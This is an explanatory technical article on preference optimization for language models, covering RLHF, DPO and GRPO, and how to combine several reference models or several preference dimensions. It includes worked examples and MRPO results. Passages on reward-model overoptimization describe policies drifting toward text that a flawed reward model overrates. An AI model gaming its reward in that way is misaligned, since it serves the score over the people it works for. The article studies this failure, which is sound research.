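# Multi-reference and multi-objective preference optimization: training language models with several reference models or several preference dimensions

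## Preference optimization with one reward and one reference

Preference optimization trains language models on comparisons between responses. People or another model pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the better one more probable. Developers use it after a model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions from worked examples. The standard version measures quality with one score, the reward, and keeps the model close to one fixed earlier model, the reference. Multi-reference methods keep the model close to several reference models, and multi-objective methods train it on several scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Both start from the mathematics of the standard version.

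### From comparisons to a reward

A language model can be treated as a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ ($w$ for "win") and a rejected response $y_l$ ($l$ for "lose").

The usual bridge from such verdicts to a numerical score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

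$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the gap between two rewards is zero, the judge is equally likely to prefer either response. When the gap is one, the judge prefers the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and when it is three, 95% of the time. To estimate the rewards, developers train a reward model, typically a language model that outputs a single number, to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The verdicts determine only the gaps, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction. This property will be useful below.

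### The penalized objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to score well on the learned reward while charging it for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood when preference training began:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

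The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give the same distribution and grows as their distributions move apart. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Gathering both terms under one average turns the objective into $-\beta$ times the average of $\log\big[\pi \,/\, (\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})\big]$. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$. The objective is now $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to set the policy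 equal to $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by β. If there are only two responses, the reference gives A 80% and B 20%, and B's reward is one point higher, then the optimal policy gives B 40% with β = 1. It gives B 22% with β = 10, barely above the reference's 20%, and 99.98% with β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward.

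Computing the optimal policy directly from the formula is impractical because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible text. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them, and adjusting the policy. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO).

### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence depends on which distribution we average over. The objective above uses the reverse direction, which averages over the policy's responses. The forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over responses from the reference model.

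If the reference gives two responses probabilities of 99% and 1% while the policy gives them 50% each, the reverse divergence is 1.61 and the forward divergence is 0.64. Swapping the two models' probabilities swaps these values. Reverse KL is therefore large when the policy often produces a response that the reference almost never would, whereas forward KL is large when the policy rarely produces a response that is common under the reference. Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives such a response zero probability.

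The direction of the KL divergence also changes the solution. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) compares the two directions. Under forward KL, the optimal policy is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,/\,(c(x) - r(x,y))$, where $c(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Unlike the reverse-KL solution, it has no exponential. In the 80/20 example with β = 0.1, the forward solution gives response A about 8%, while the reverse solution gives it 0.02%. The choice of direction is mostly a matter of taste with one reference, but it determines the form of the average when there are several references that disagree.

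### Training on pairs directly: DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the solution also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the one that nobody can compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it has the same value for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards. Subtract one from the other and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of the human verdict that contains no reward model, only the policy and the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy to make the recorded verdicts probable under that formula, by minimizing

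$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the dataset. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward: a response scores well to the extent that the policy has made it more probable than the reference does. Each step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round.

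DPO does not sample or compute a KL divergence during training; the KL constraint is implicit in the use of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). In the original experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. DPO is practical for multi-reference work because, once several references are combined into one distribution, that distribution can replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss without other changes.

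### Training on groups of samples: GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, still uses reinforcement learning but needs fewer computing resources than PPO. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, which it compares with the reward a response actually gets. GRPO replaces this estimate with the average reward of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of every token in the response, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can go. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss.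 The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per question and set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04.

### What the reference does, and how much of it to use

Staying close to the reference, which already produces fluent and varied text, keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses. It also limits the damage from errors in the reward. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a policy optimized for high reward will drift towards text that the reward model scores too highly.

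Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this drift in an artificial setting. A large, 6-billion-parameter reward model provided labels in place of human judges, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. As a policy optimized against one of the smaller models moved away from its starting point, its score from the large model first rose and then fell.

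DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its performance shows the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses, at seven values of β each. When β was low, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. When β was high, the policies had less room to move away from the reference model. They progressed more slowly, and their implicit rewards tracked response length more closely. The smallest model over-optimized the most. The largest showed little or no over-optimization when trained with IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses.

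The right amount of movement also depends on how much preference data there is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a bound on the achievable gain that grows as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL budget exceeds that logarithm, moving further from the reference adds no gain and only increases exposure to the reward's errors. By this bound, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. The paper's experiments, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted curve closely ($R^2$ = 0.992 in the main test). A plain logarithm fits almost as well (0.990), so the exact shape remains open, but growth is slow in either case. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the tests selected or reweighted sampled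 responses without training a policy, so how the rule carries over to a full training run with human judges is still untested.

How much the penalty itself restrains the policy is much less clear. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty gave no better result at a given KL distance from the starting model. It had about the same effect as stopping the run earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a coefficient of only 0.001. Their policies typically stayed within 100 units of KL, so the penalty subtracted at most about 0.1 from the reward, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

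Some recent work on mathematical reasoning trains without the KL term. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *AgentMath* (2025) leave it out of GRPO-style training to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards the policy only for a correct final answer, which probably leaves less to exploit than a learned reward does. Helpfulness and harmlessness, the qualities that most multi-objective work tries to balance, can't be checked against a correct answer, so the case for a reference is stronger there.

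### More than one preference dimension

Helpfulness and harmlessness became the standard test case through data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic in 2022. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response, so training for harmlessness requires flipping the labels. The first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Under the instructions, crowdworkers largely relied on their own intuition about what counted as helpful or harmful, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

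A preference dimension is an aspect of a response that one can judge separately, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Neither of these two reduces to the other. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on a mixture of the two could handle both.

With two dimensions, "better" needs a new definition. Take four policies with scores between 0 and 1:

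| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 |

B beats D on both dimensions, so B dominates D and there is no reason to choose D. Among A, B and C, switching to a policy that is better on one dimension means doing worse on the other. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Choosing among them requires a judgment about how much each dimension matters, which the scores don't provide.

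To compare whole sets of policies, researchers often use the hypervolume: with two dimensions, the area that the set dominates, measured from some fixed worst corner. Starting from (0, 0), C covers a strip of width 0.3 and height 0.8, B extends the area by 0.3 × 0.7, and A by 0.3 × 0.3. The total is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.54, and D adds nothing. A new policy at (0.8, 0.6) would raise the total to 0.60. The number is convenient but depends on the corner. Measured from (0.3, 0.3), the original set covers 0.12, all of it due to B, and A and C have become worthless. (Papers call this corner the "reference point"; it has nothing to do with a reference model.)

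Methods can be compared in the same way with KL divergence from the reference as one of the axes. The DPO paper used 22 training runs on writing positive film reviews to plot the reward each method achieved at each KL value, and DPO's front lay above PPO's throughout.

### The two single choices

The penalized objective contains one reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and one reward, $r$. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, argue that a single reference leaves unused what other openly available models have learned, and they replace it with an average of several models. A single reward combines all judgments about a response into one number, most simply through a weighted sum, so someone has to decide how much helpfulness counts relative to harmlessness before training begins.

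## Three ways to average several references

One way to keep a policy close to several references is to charge it for its distance from each of them. Le and colleagues write this objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k), \qquad \sum_{k}\alpha_k = 1$$

where $\pi_k$ is reference $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. The prompt $x$ is the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out. The weights divide the penalty among the references.

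The policy that solves this problem with $K$ penalties also solves the standard problem with one penalty, whose reference is an average of the original references.

### Reverse KL gives the geometric mean

The proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) &= \sum_y \pi(y)\sum_k \alpha_k \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)} \\
&= \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\prod_k \pi_k(y)^{\alpha_k}} \\
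&= \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{geo}}) - \log F
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of KL divergence. The second follows because the weights sum to one and a weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. That product is the weighted geometric mean of the references' probabilities. Its values generally sum to less than one, so the third line divides it by its sum, $F=\sum_y\prod_k \pi_k(y)^{\alpha_k}$, to get a probability distribution $\pi_{\text{geo}}$.

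The policy has no influence on $F$. Maximizing the multi-reference objective is therefore the same as ordinary training with $\pi_{\text{geo}}$ as the reference, and the solution has the familiar form:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y)^{\alpha_k}\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

The leftover term $-\log F$ measures how much the references differ. It is zero if they all give the same distribution and positive otherwise. No policy's average KL divergence from the references can be lower than this value.

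*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, gives this exact solution. A year earlier, Le and colleagues had called an exact closed form "challenging" because the KL terms are nonlinear. The nonlinearity doesn't prevent an exact solution, because each term splits into $\sum_y \pi\log\pi$, which is the same for every reference, and $-\sum_y \pi\log\pi_k$, which is linear in the policy. Averaging over references affects only the linear part, where it replaces $\log\pi_k$ with the average of the logarithms.

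### A lower bound gives the harmonic mean

Le and colleagues replaced the objective with a simpler one that is never larger. Their tool is Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)} \;\le\; \log\sum_k \alpha_k\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)} = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\tilde\pi(y)}, \qquad \tilde\pi(y) = \Big(\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y)}\Big)^{-1}$$

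The right-hand side overstates the penalty, so substituting it into the objective gives a lower bound on the true value. The policy that maximizes this bound is proportional to $\tilde\pi(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where the combined reference $\tilde\pi$ is the weighted harmonic mean of the references. As Le and colleagues note, the values of $\tilde\pi$ need not sum to one, but dividing by their sum normalizes them without changing the solution.

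Maximizing a lower bound doesn't in general maximize the quantity it bounds. For any policy, the true objective falls short of its maximum by β times the KL divergence from that policy to $\pi^*$, so the harmonic solution falls short by β times the KL divergence from it to the geometric solution. If the references agree on every response, Jensen's inequality is an equality and the shortfall is zero. The shortfall can become large when they disagree, which is also when using several references instead of one matters most.

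### Forward KL gives the arithmetic mean

With forward KL, each term splits as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_k(y)\log\pi_k(y) - \sum_y \pi_k(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The policy appears only in the second part, which is linear in $\pi_k$. Averaging over the references with weights $\alpha_k$ therefore replaces $\pi_k$ with the arithmetic mean $\pi_{\text{ari}}(y)=\sum_k\alpha_k\pi_k(y)$, up to a constant.

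The optimal policy is the earlier forward-KL solution with this mean as the reference, $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ari}}(y)/(c-r(y))$. The normalizing constant $c$ has no general formula, but *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* shows that it lies between the highest reward and the highest reward plus $\beta$, so a simple numerical search finds it for a short list of responses.

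### A worked example

Take three possible responses and two references that disagree sharply. One strongly favors A and almost never produces C, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, and after normalization, the three averages are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reference | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Second reference | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
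| Geometric mean | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Both references give B a probability of 19%. The arithmetic mean leaves it at 19%, but the geometric mean raises it to 52% and the harmonic mean to 83%, making B the most probable response under both. Before normalization, B has 0.19 under both of these means, while A has $\sqrt{0.80\times 0.01}\approx 0.09$ under the geometric mean and about 0.02 under the harmonic mean. Dividing by the totals then raises B's probability.

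The disagreement constant $-\log F$ is 1.00 here, so the lowest average KL divergence any policy can have from the two references is 1.00. For a policy equal to the harmonic mean, the average is 1.21.

The three methods still give different policies when a reward is added. Suppose A has a reward of 1, B and C have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The probabilities of (A, B, C) are then (0.76, 0.08, 0.16) for forward KL, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for the exact reverse-KL solution, and (0.41, 0.53, 0.06) for the harmonic approximation. The approximation produces the rewarded response much less often than the exact solution, and it scores 0.13 lower on the true multi-reference objective, which is reward minus penalty.

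The geometric and harmonic means generally keep only responses that are reasonably likely under every reference, while the arithmetic mean keeps any response that is likely under at least one. If a single reference gives a response zero probability, so do the geometric and harmonic means. Language models rarely give exactly zero, so these two means usually make such a response very unlikely rather than exclude it. For example, a response with probability 0.01 under one reference and $10^{-12}$ under another has an arithmetic mean of 0.005, a geometric mean of $10^{-7}$ and a harmonic mean of $2\times10^{-12}$, all before normalization.

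This fits poorly with the usual reason for using several references, which is to combine knowledge from different models. If only one reference gives a good answer high probability, the geometric mean makes that answer less likely than under that reference alone, unless the others spread their probability so thinly that normalization offsets the reduction. The harmonic mean usually lowers the answer's probability even more.

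The reverse-KL averages make more sense when the references have learned what to avoid. A model that almost never gives dangerous instructions lowers their probability in the combined reference, even if the other models often produce them. With two equally weighted references, the arithmetic mean could lower that probability by no more than half.

### Whole responses make the averages more extreme

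A language model computes a response's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between references compound. If two references differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, their log-probabilities for a 200-token response differ by 20, and one assigns the response a probability about 485 million times as high as the other does.

Suppose the log-probabilities of such a response are −200 and −220. With equal weights and before normalization, the logarithm of the arithmetic mean is −200.7, of the geometric mean −210, and of the harmonic mean −219.3. At this length the arithmetic mean is almost exactly half the larger probability and the harmonic mean is about twice the smaller, so only the geometric mean still depends substantially on both references.

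The weights likewise have much less effect on the harmonic and arithmetic means than on the geometric mean. Increasing the weight of the more favorable reference from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the logarithm of the geometric mean by 8, but raises the logarithm of the harmonic mean by only 1.6 and of the arithmetic mean by 0.6. Tuning the α's with a harmonic reference may therefore change very little.

If one reference gives both responses in a pair a much lower probability than the other references do, perhaps because it is a weaker model, the harmonic mean is approximately that reference's probability divided by its weight. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so the weight cancels and training reduces to ordinary DPO against the reference that fits the data worst. Le and colleagues' method, MRPO, limits such mismatches by clipping the other references'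 log-probabilities to a range around those of the first.

### Exact DPO with several references

DPO works with any single reference, so we can put $\pi_{\text{geo}}$ into its loss. The normalizing constant $F$ is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels, just as $Z(x)$ did. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta\sum_k\alpha_k\log\frac{\pi_k(y_w)}{\pi_k(y_l)}\right)$$

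The exact method adds only a weighted average of the references' log-probabilities. These log-probabilities can be computed for each response before training starts, so the method is no harder to implement than the harmonic approximation. It also avoids summing reciprocals of very small probabilities.

The same simplification helps reinforcement learning. For a sampled response, the penalty estimate is the weighted average of $\log(\pi/\pi_k)$ over the references, so there is no need to calculate the combined reference.

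A cruder alternative is to compute a separate DPO loss for each reference and average the losses. Le and colleagues argue that a combined reference is better because its loss gives a larger correction than the averaged losses when the policy misranks a pair relative to every reference, and a smaller correction when the policy ranks the pair correctly. In DPO the size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the implicit reward of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one.

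The claim holds for the exact loss, where the combined $d$ is the weighted average of the individual values. The sigmoid is concave for positive $d$, so the sigmoid of an average is at least the average of the sigmoids. For negative $d$ it is convex, and the inequality reverses.

But the claim doesn't hold in general for the harmonic mean, which Le and colleagues use. Let β be 1 and let the policy give both responses the same probability. One reference gives the preferred response 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10, and the other gives them 0.05 and 0.04. Relative to both references, the policy undervalues the preferred response. The step is proportional to 0.611 for the averaged losses, 0.613 for the exact loss and 0.583 for the harmonic one. The differences are small, but the harmonic step is smaller than the step for the averaged losses, contrary to the claim. Their proof goes wrong where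 it replaces a quantity with a smaller one while keeping a "greater than" sign. This error doesn't affect the method's experimental results, but it means this particular argument doesn't explain them.

Forward KL also has a DPO loss. Solving its optimal policy for the reward gives $r(y)=c-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ari}}(y)/\pi(y)$, and $c$ cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. However, this reward uses the ratio of two whole-response probabilities, while the usual one uses the logarithm of a ratio. If the policy's log-probability for a response is 20 below the combined reference's, the usual implicit reward is −20β and this one is about −485 million β, ignoring constants. Training on this reward looks impractical for long responses unless the ratio is limited.

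### Choosing the weights

The formulas leave the weights open. With reverse KL, the best value the objective can reach for given weights is

$$V(\alpha) = \beta\log\sum_y \exp\!\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\log\pi_k(y) + r(y)/\beta\Big)$$

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* suggests choosing, for each prompt, the weights that maximize this value. But for any prompt, some single reference does at least as well by this criterion as every mixture. The value is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions of the weights, so it is convex in the weights. A convex function on a set of weights that sum to one reaches its maximum at a corner, where one weight is one and the others are zero.

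A corollary in the same paper supports this by showing that the best value with several references is at most the weighted average of the best values with each reference alone. With no reward in the worked example, the best value is zero with either reference alone, because the policy can copy that reference, but −1.00β with both.

The reason is that a policy can satisfy one reference more easily than several that disagree. So a high value of the penalized objective does not justify adding references. The justification has to come from elsewhere, such as evidence that a mixture guards better against errors in the reward, or a wish to preserve certain behavior of each model. Experiments have to test whether a mixture does either.

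### How many comparisons the theory requires

The same paper bounds the loss from estimating the reward from a limited number of comparisons. Its procedure samples pairs of responses from the combined reference, collects a preference for each pair, fits a reward to those preferences, and then finds the policy that maximizes the penalized objective with that reward. The bound compares this policy with the one the true reward would have produced.

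It rests on three main assumptions. Rewards must not exceed some maximum $R$. The fitted reward must come from a finite set of $M$ candidates. And the combined reference must cover the responses that matter: no policy within the permitted KL distance may give a response more than $C$ times the probability it has under the combined reference. Given $n$ comparisons, the shortfall in the penalized objective is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

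$$\frac{C}{\beta}\cdot 128\,R^2 e^{4R}\cdot\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}$$

This bound is for reverse KL, and doubling the data halves it. If we count only the reward and not the penalty, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With forward KL, the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ whether or not we count the penalty. The forward-KL result for the reward alone sets β to $1/n$, so the references restrain the policy less as the data grows. With 10,000 comparisons, β would be 0.0001.

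The paper credits *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) with the same $1/n$ rate for a single reference, so the rate doesn't come from having several. Earlier analyses of KL-regularized training had found no better rate than for training without the KL penalty.

The bound is very loose as a practical estimate. With a maximum reward of 1, β = 0.1, a million candidate rewards, δ = 5% and the best possible coverage ($C=1$), the bound is still 1.17 after a million comparisons, which is larger than the maximum reward. It describes how the error falls as data grows, but a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons to collect.

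Using several references changes the bound only through the coverage constant $C$. In the worked example, if we ignore the KL limit, $C$ is one divided by the smallest probability in the reference. That is 100 for either original reference but only 4.1 for their geometric mean, so the same guarantee would need about 24 times fewer comparisons. Adding a reference helps when it gives more probability to responses that the others rarely produce, but it can raise $C$ if it gives some responses very little probability itself. For example, a reference that gives two responses 50% each has a $C$ of 2, and averaging it geometrically with one that gives them 99.9% and 0.1% raises $C$ to 33.

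The data requirement is also hard to meet. The arithmetic mean can be sampled easily by picking a reference at random according to the weights and generating the whole response with it. Sampling from the geometric mean is much harder because $F$ sums over every possible text. Some methods that mix models during generation average and renormalize the next-token probabilities at each step, but this gives a different distribution because the renormalizing factors depend on the text so far. Preference datasets also usually contain responses from models other than the references.

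For DPO, the paper must also assume that the implicit rewards stay bounded. Otherwise, DPO can fail when the reference covers only some of the possible responses.

### Averaging references is averaging rewards

So far the references could be any models. Often, though, they are specialists that developers trained from one base model $\pi_0$, each on its own reward $r_k$. If each of them is the exact optimum for its reward with the same β, then $\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\exp(r_k(y)/\beta)$, and their geometric mean is

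$$\pi_{\text{geo}}(y) \;\propto\; \prod_k\Big[\pi_0(y)\,e^{r_k(y)/\beta}\Big]^{\alpha_k} = \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k\alpha_k r_k(y)\Big)$$

This is the optimal policy for the weighted average of the rewards, with the base model as the only reference. Averaging specialists geometrically (multi-reference) therefore gives the same policy as training one model on averaged rewards (multi-objective), and the reference weights $\alpha_k$ serve as the preference weights $w_j$.

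A base model might give three responses equal probability. The first is helpful but harmful, the second is fairly helpful and fairly harmless, and the third is a harmless but unhelpful refusal. Their helpfulness rewards are 2, 1.5 and 0, their harmlessness rewards are 0, 1.5 and 2, and β is 1. The helpfulness specialist gives the responses probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%, and the harmlessness specialist gives them 8%, 35% and 57%. Neither specialist makes the second response the most likely. The geometric mean of the two specialists' distributions gives 27%, 45% and 27%, exactly what training on the average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1 would give.

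If developers trained the specialists with different penalties, the exponent becomes $\sum_k \alpha_k r_k/\beta_k$. With equal weights $\alpha_k$, a specialist trained with β = 0.1 then counts five times as much per unit of reward as one trained with β = 0.5. When people combine models that others have trained, the effective weights will therefore probably differ from the nominal ones.

Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, but a weaker form of the identity still holds. Any model that gives positive probability to the same responses as the base is the optimum for its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$, so the geometric mean is the optimum for the average of these implicit rewards. Whether they match the rewards that developers intended depends on how well each training run went.

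The other two averages also correspond to ways of combining rewards. Up to an offset for each specialist, the arithmetic mean scores a response by a smoothed maximum of its rewards, so a response can score high by doing very well on one dimension. The harmonic mean uses a smoothed minimum, so a response that does badly on one dimension scores low however well it does on the others.

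## Training against several references, and whether it beats one

Two groups have compared DPO with several reference models to DPO with one, and reached opposite conclusions. Le and colleagues found that adding one or two references improved 7-billion-parameter models on every average they report. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a much smaller model with seven references and found that almost any one of them alone did better than nearly every way of combining them.

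### How MRPO treats one pair

Le and colleagues' method, multi-reference preference optimization (MRPO), runs DPO against the harmonic mean of the references. The policy starts as a copy of the first reference, but models from different families can give the same response log-probabilities that differ by hundreds. With β = 0.1, a mismatch of 100 shifts the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses by 10. If the shift favors the rejected response, the loss on that pair is about 10, compared with 0.69 when the two rewards are equal.

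MRPO therefore keeps the log-probability from every other reference within a band around the first reference's:

$$\log\hat\pi_k(y) = \min\Big(\max\big(\log\pi_k(y),\,(1+\epsilon)\log\pi_1(y)\big),\,(1-\epsilon)\log\pi_1(y)\Big)$$

Log-probabilities are negative, so $(1+\epsilon)\log\pi_1(y)$ is the lower edge of the range. If the first reference assigns a response a log-probability of −200 and ε is 0.1, the range runs from −220 to −180, and the method moves any value outside it to the nearer edge.

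The width of the band adapts to each response:

$$\epsilon(y) = \epsilon_{\max}\,\frac{\big|\sum_k\log\pi_k(y)\big|}{\big|\sum_k\log\pi_k(y_w)\big|+\big|\sum_k\log\pi_k(y_l)\big|}$$

The two responses in a pair share a total of $\epsilon_{\max}$, and the less probable one gets the larger part. Le and colleagues treat a high probability as a sign that the references are reliable, so the update should be small, and a low probability as a reason to allow more exploration.

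The weights also vary from pair to pair:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\big|\log\pi_k(y_w)-\log\pi_k(y_l)\big|}{\sum_i\big|\log\pi_i(y_w)-\log\pi_i(y_l)\big|}$$

A reference that separates the two responses more sharply counts for more, whichever response it favors.

Suppose the first reference assigns log-probabilities of −200 to the preferred response and −100 to the rejected one, the second assigns −260 and −90, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is 0.1. Then ε is 0.071 for the preferred response and 0.029 for the rejected one, and clipping moves the second reference's values to −214.2 and −97.1. Before clipping, the gaps between the two responses are 100 for the first reference and 170 for the second, which give weights of 0.37 and 0.63. The combined reference then assigns −213.7 to the preferred response and −99.1 to the rejected one.

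At the first training step, the policy equals the first reference, so ordinary DPO would give both responses an implicit reward of zero. MRPO gives the preferred response 1.37 and the rejected one −0.09, as if the policy had mostly learned this pair already, so its step is less than half the size of DPO's.

Both adaptive rules use the log-probability of the whole response, which makes them sensitive to length. For example, if two references average log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.5 per token on both a 200-token response and a 100-token one, the gaps between the responses' total log-probabilities are 100 and 150. The reference that predicts the text worse therefore gets 60% of the weight, even though neither reference distinguishes the responses in quality.

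On three small datasets, the adaptive rule matched or beat the best of three fixed weights (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), but the differences were minor. We would expect this because the harmonic mean is insensitive to its weights. Le and colleagues kept the adaptive rule partly to avoid tuning.

The main alternative, Multi-DPO, is the weighted average of separate DPO losses. It also needs clipping, since Le and colleagues' runs did not converge without it.

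### Results with two and three references

The small-data experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and OpenHermes-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. One served as the policy and first reference, the other as the second reference. Training took three passes through each dataset with β = 0.1 and updated only small added matrices (LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning). Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Le and colleagues report these averages over five runs, in percent:

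| Method | General (364 training pairs), Llama policy | AI topics (502), Llama policy | Math (2,178), Llama policy | Math, Mistral policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one reference | 93.9 | 94.4 | 54.8 | 52.2 |
| PPO with several KL penalties | 67.6 | 83.3 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| DPO plus a distillation loss | 78.4 | 94.3 | 46.9 | 51.8 |
| Multi-DPO | 95.6 | 95.5 | 41.1 | 50.8 |
| "Mean Ref" | 95.9 | 95.6 | 45.6 | 51.3 |
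| MRPO | 97.2 | 97.0 | 61.3 | 56.0 |

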